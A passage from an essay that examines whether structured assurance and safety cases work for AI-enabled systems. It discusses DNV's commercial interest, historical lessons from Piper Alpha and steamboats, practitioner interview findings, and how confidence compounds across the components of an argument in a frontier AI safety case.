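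### Do assurance cases work?

DNV sells assurance services and offers training in its own practices, so it gains if companies decide that AI needs assurance. Its *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* predicts that better assurance tools will almost certainly create a market for such services. DNV has also claimed that 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because companies cannot trust them to scale safely. Pilots can fail for other reasons, such as cost or poor data, and the figure needs independent support. DNV funds the research at York and Berkeley, so although that research may provide useful methods, it is not fully independent evidence for DNV's approach.

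The case for structured arguments has a longer history. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) recounts the public inquiry into the explosions and fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The inquiry concluded that operators should present their safety assessments as a safety case and update it regularly and after any major change. Writing the argument down gives a regulator or another engineer something specific to dispute. For example, anyone who reads the ferry's planning contract can ask about the overlooked kayak without needing access to the software.

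McGeorge and Glomsrud also point to steamboats, whose exploding boilers killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Laws that held owners and captains responsible did little good, because neither knew how to prevent the explosions. Accidents fell sharply only after engineers understood the causes and new standards applied that knowledge. This supports DNV's emphasis on gathering knowledge, but it is also a reason for caution, because nobody can yet explain the failures of a large neural network as well as engineers came to explain those of a boiler, and a well-organised argument does not provide the missing understanding.

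Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) provide better evidence on current practice in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, for which they interviewed 19 people with experience of real assurance cases in several industries. The participants' most common methods were peer review, searching for "defeaters" (reasons the argument might be wrong) and checklists. They preferred these to numerical methods, which many distrusted. They also complained of extra work, poor guidance and results that depended on who was judging. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the sample may not be typical. The study also cannot show whether the participants' confidence was justified, which would require comparing their judgements with later failures.

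The distrust of numbers has some support. Diemert and colleagues describe an earlier review in which Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of numerical confidence methods. They mostly failed, or got implausible results, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

The more components an argument depends on, the more confidence each one also needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a general-purpose AI model could not help with cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to be true, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95). With 70 such components, the same 99.3% would give only 61%. Separate arguments for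 the same claim can raise confidence. Two that are each 80% convincing give 96% together if they are independent, but two arguments that rely on the same simulator are not independent.

DNV's practice includes guidance on probabilistic models, so these objections apply to it too. The practice also usefully covers "knowledge strength", the quality of the information behind a claim. A 95% estimate based on ten years of ferry crossings deserves more trust than one based on a week of simulations. Barrett and colleagues found that trying to estimate the probabilities could improve a safety case even when the final figure was doubtful. Engineers can use rough numbers to find the weakest part of an argument and work on that first, without relying on the overall figure to decide whether the ferry should sail.
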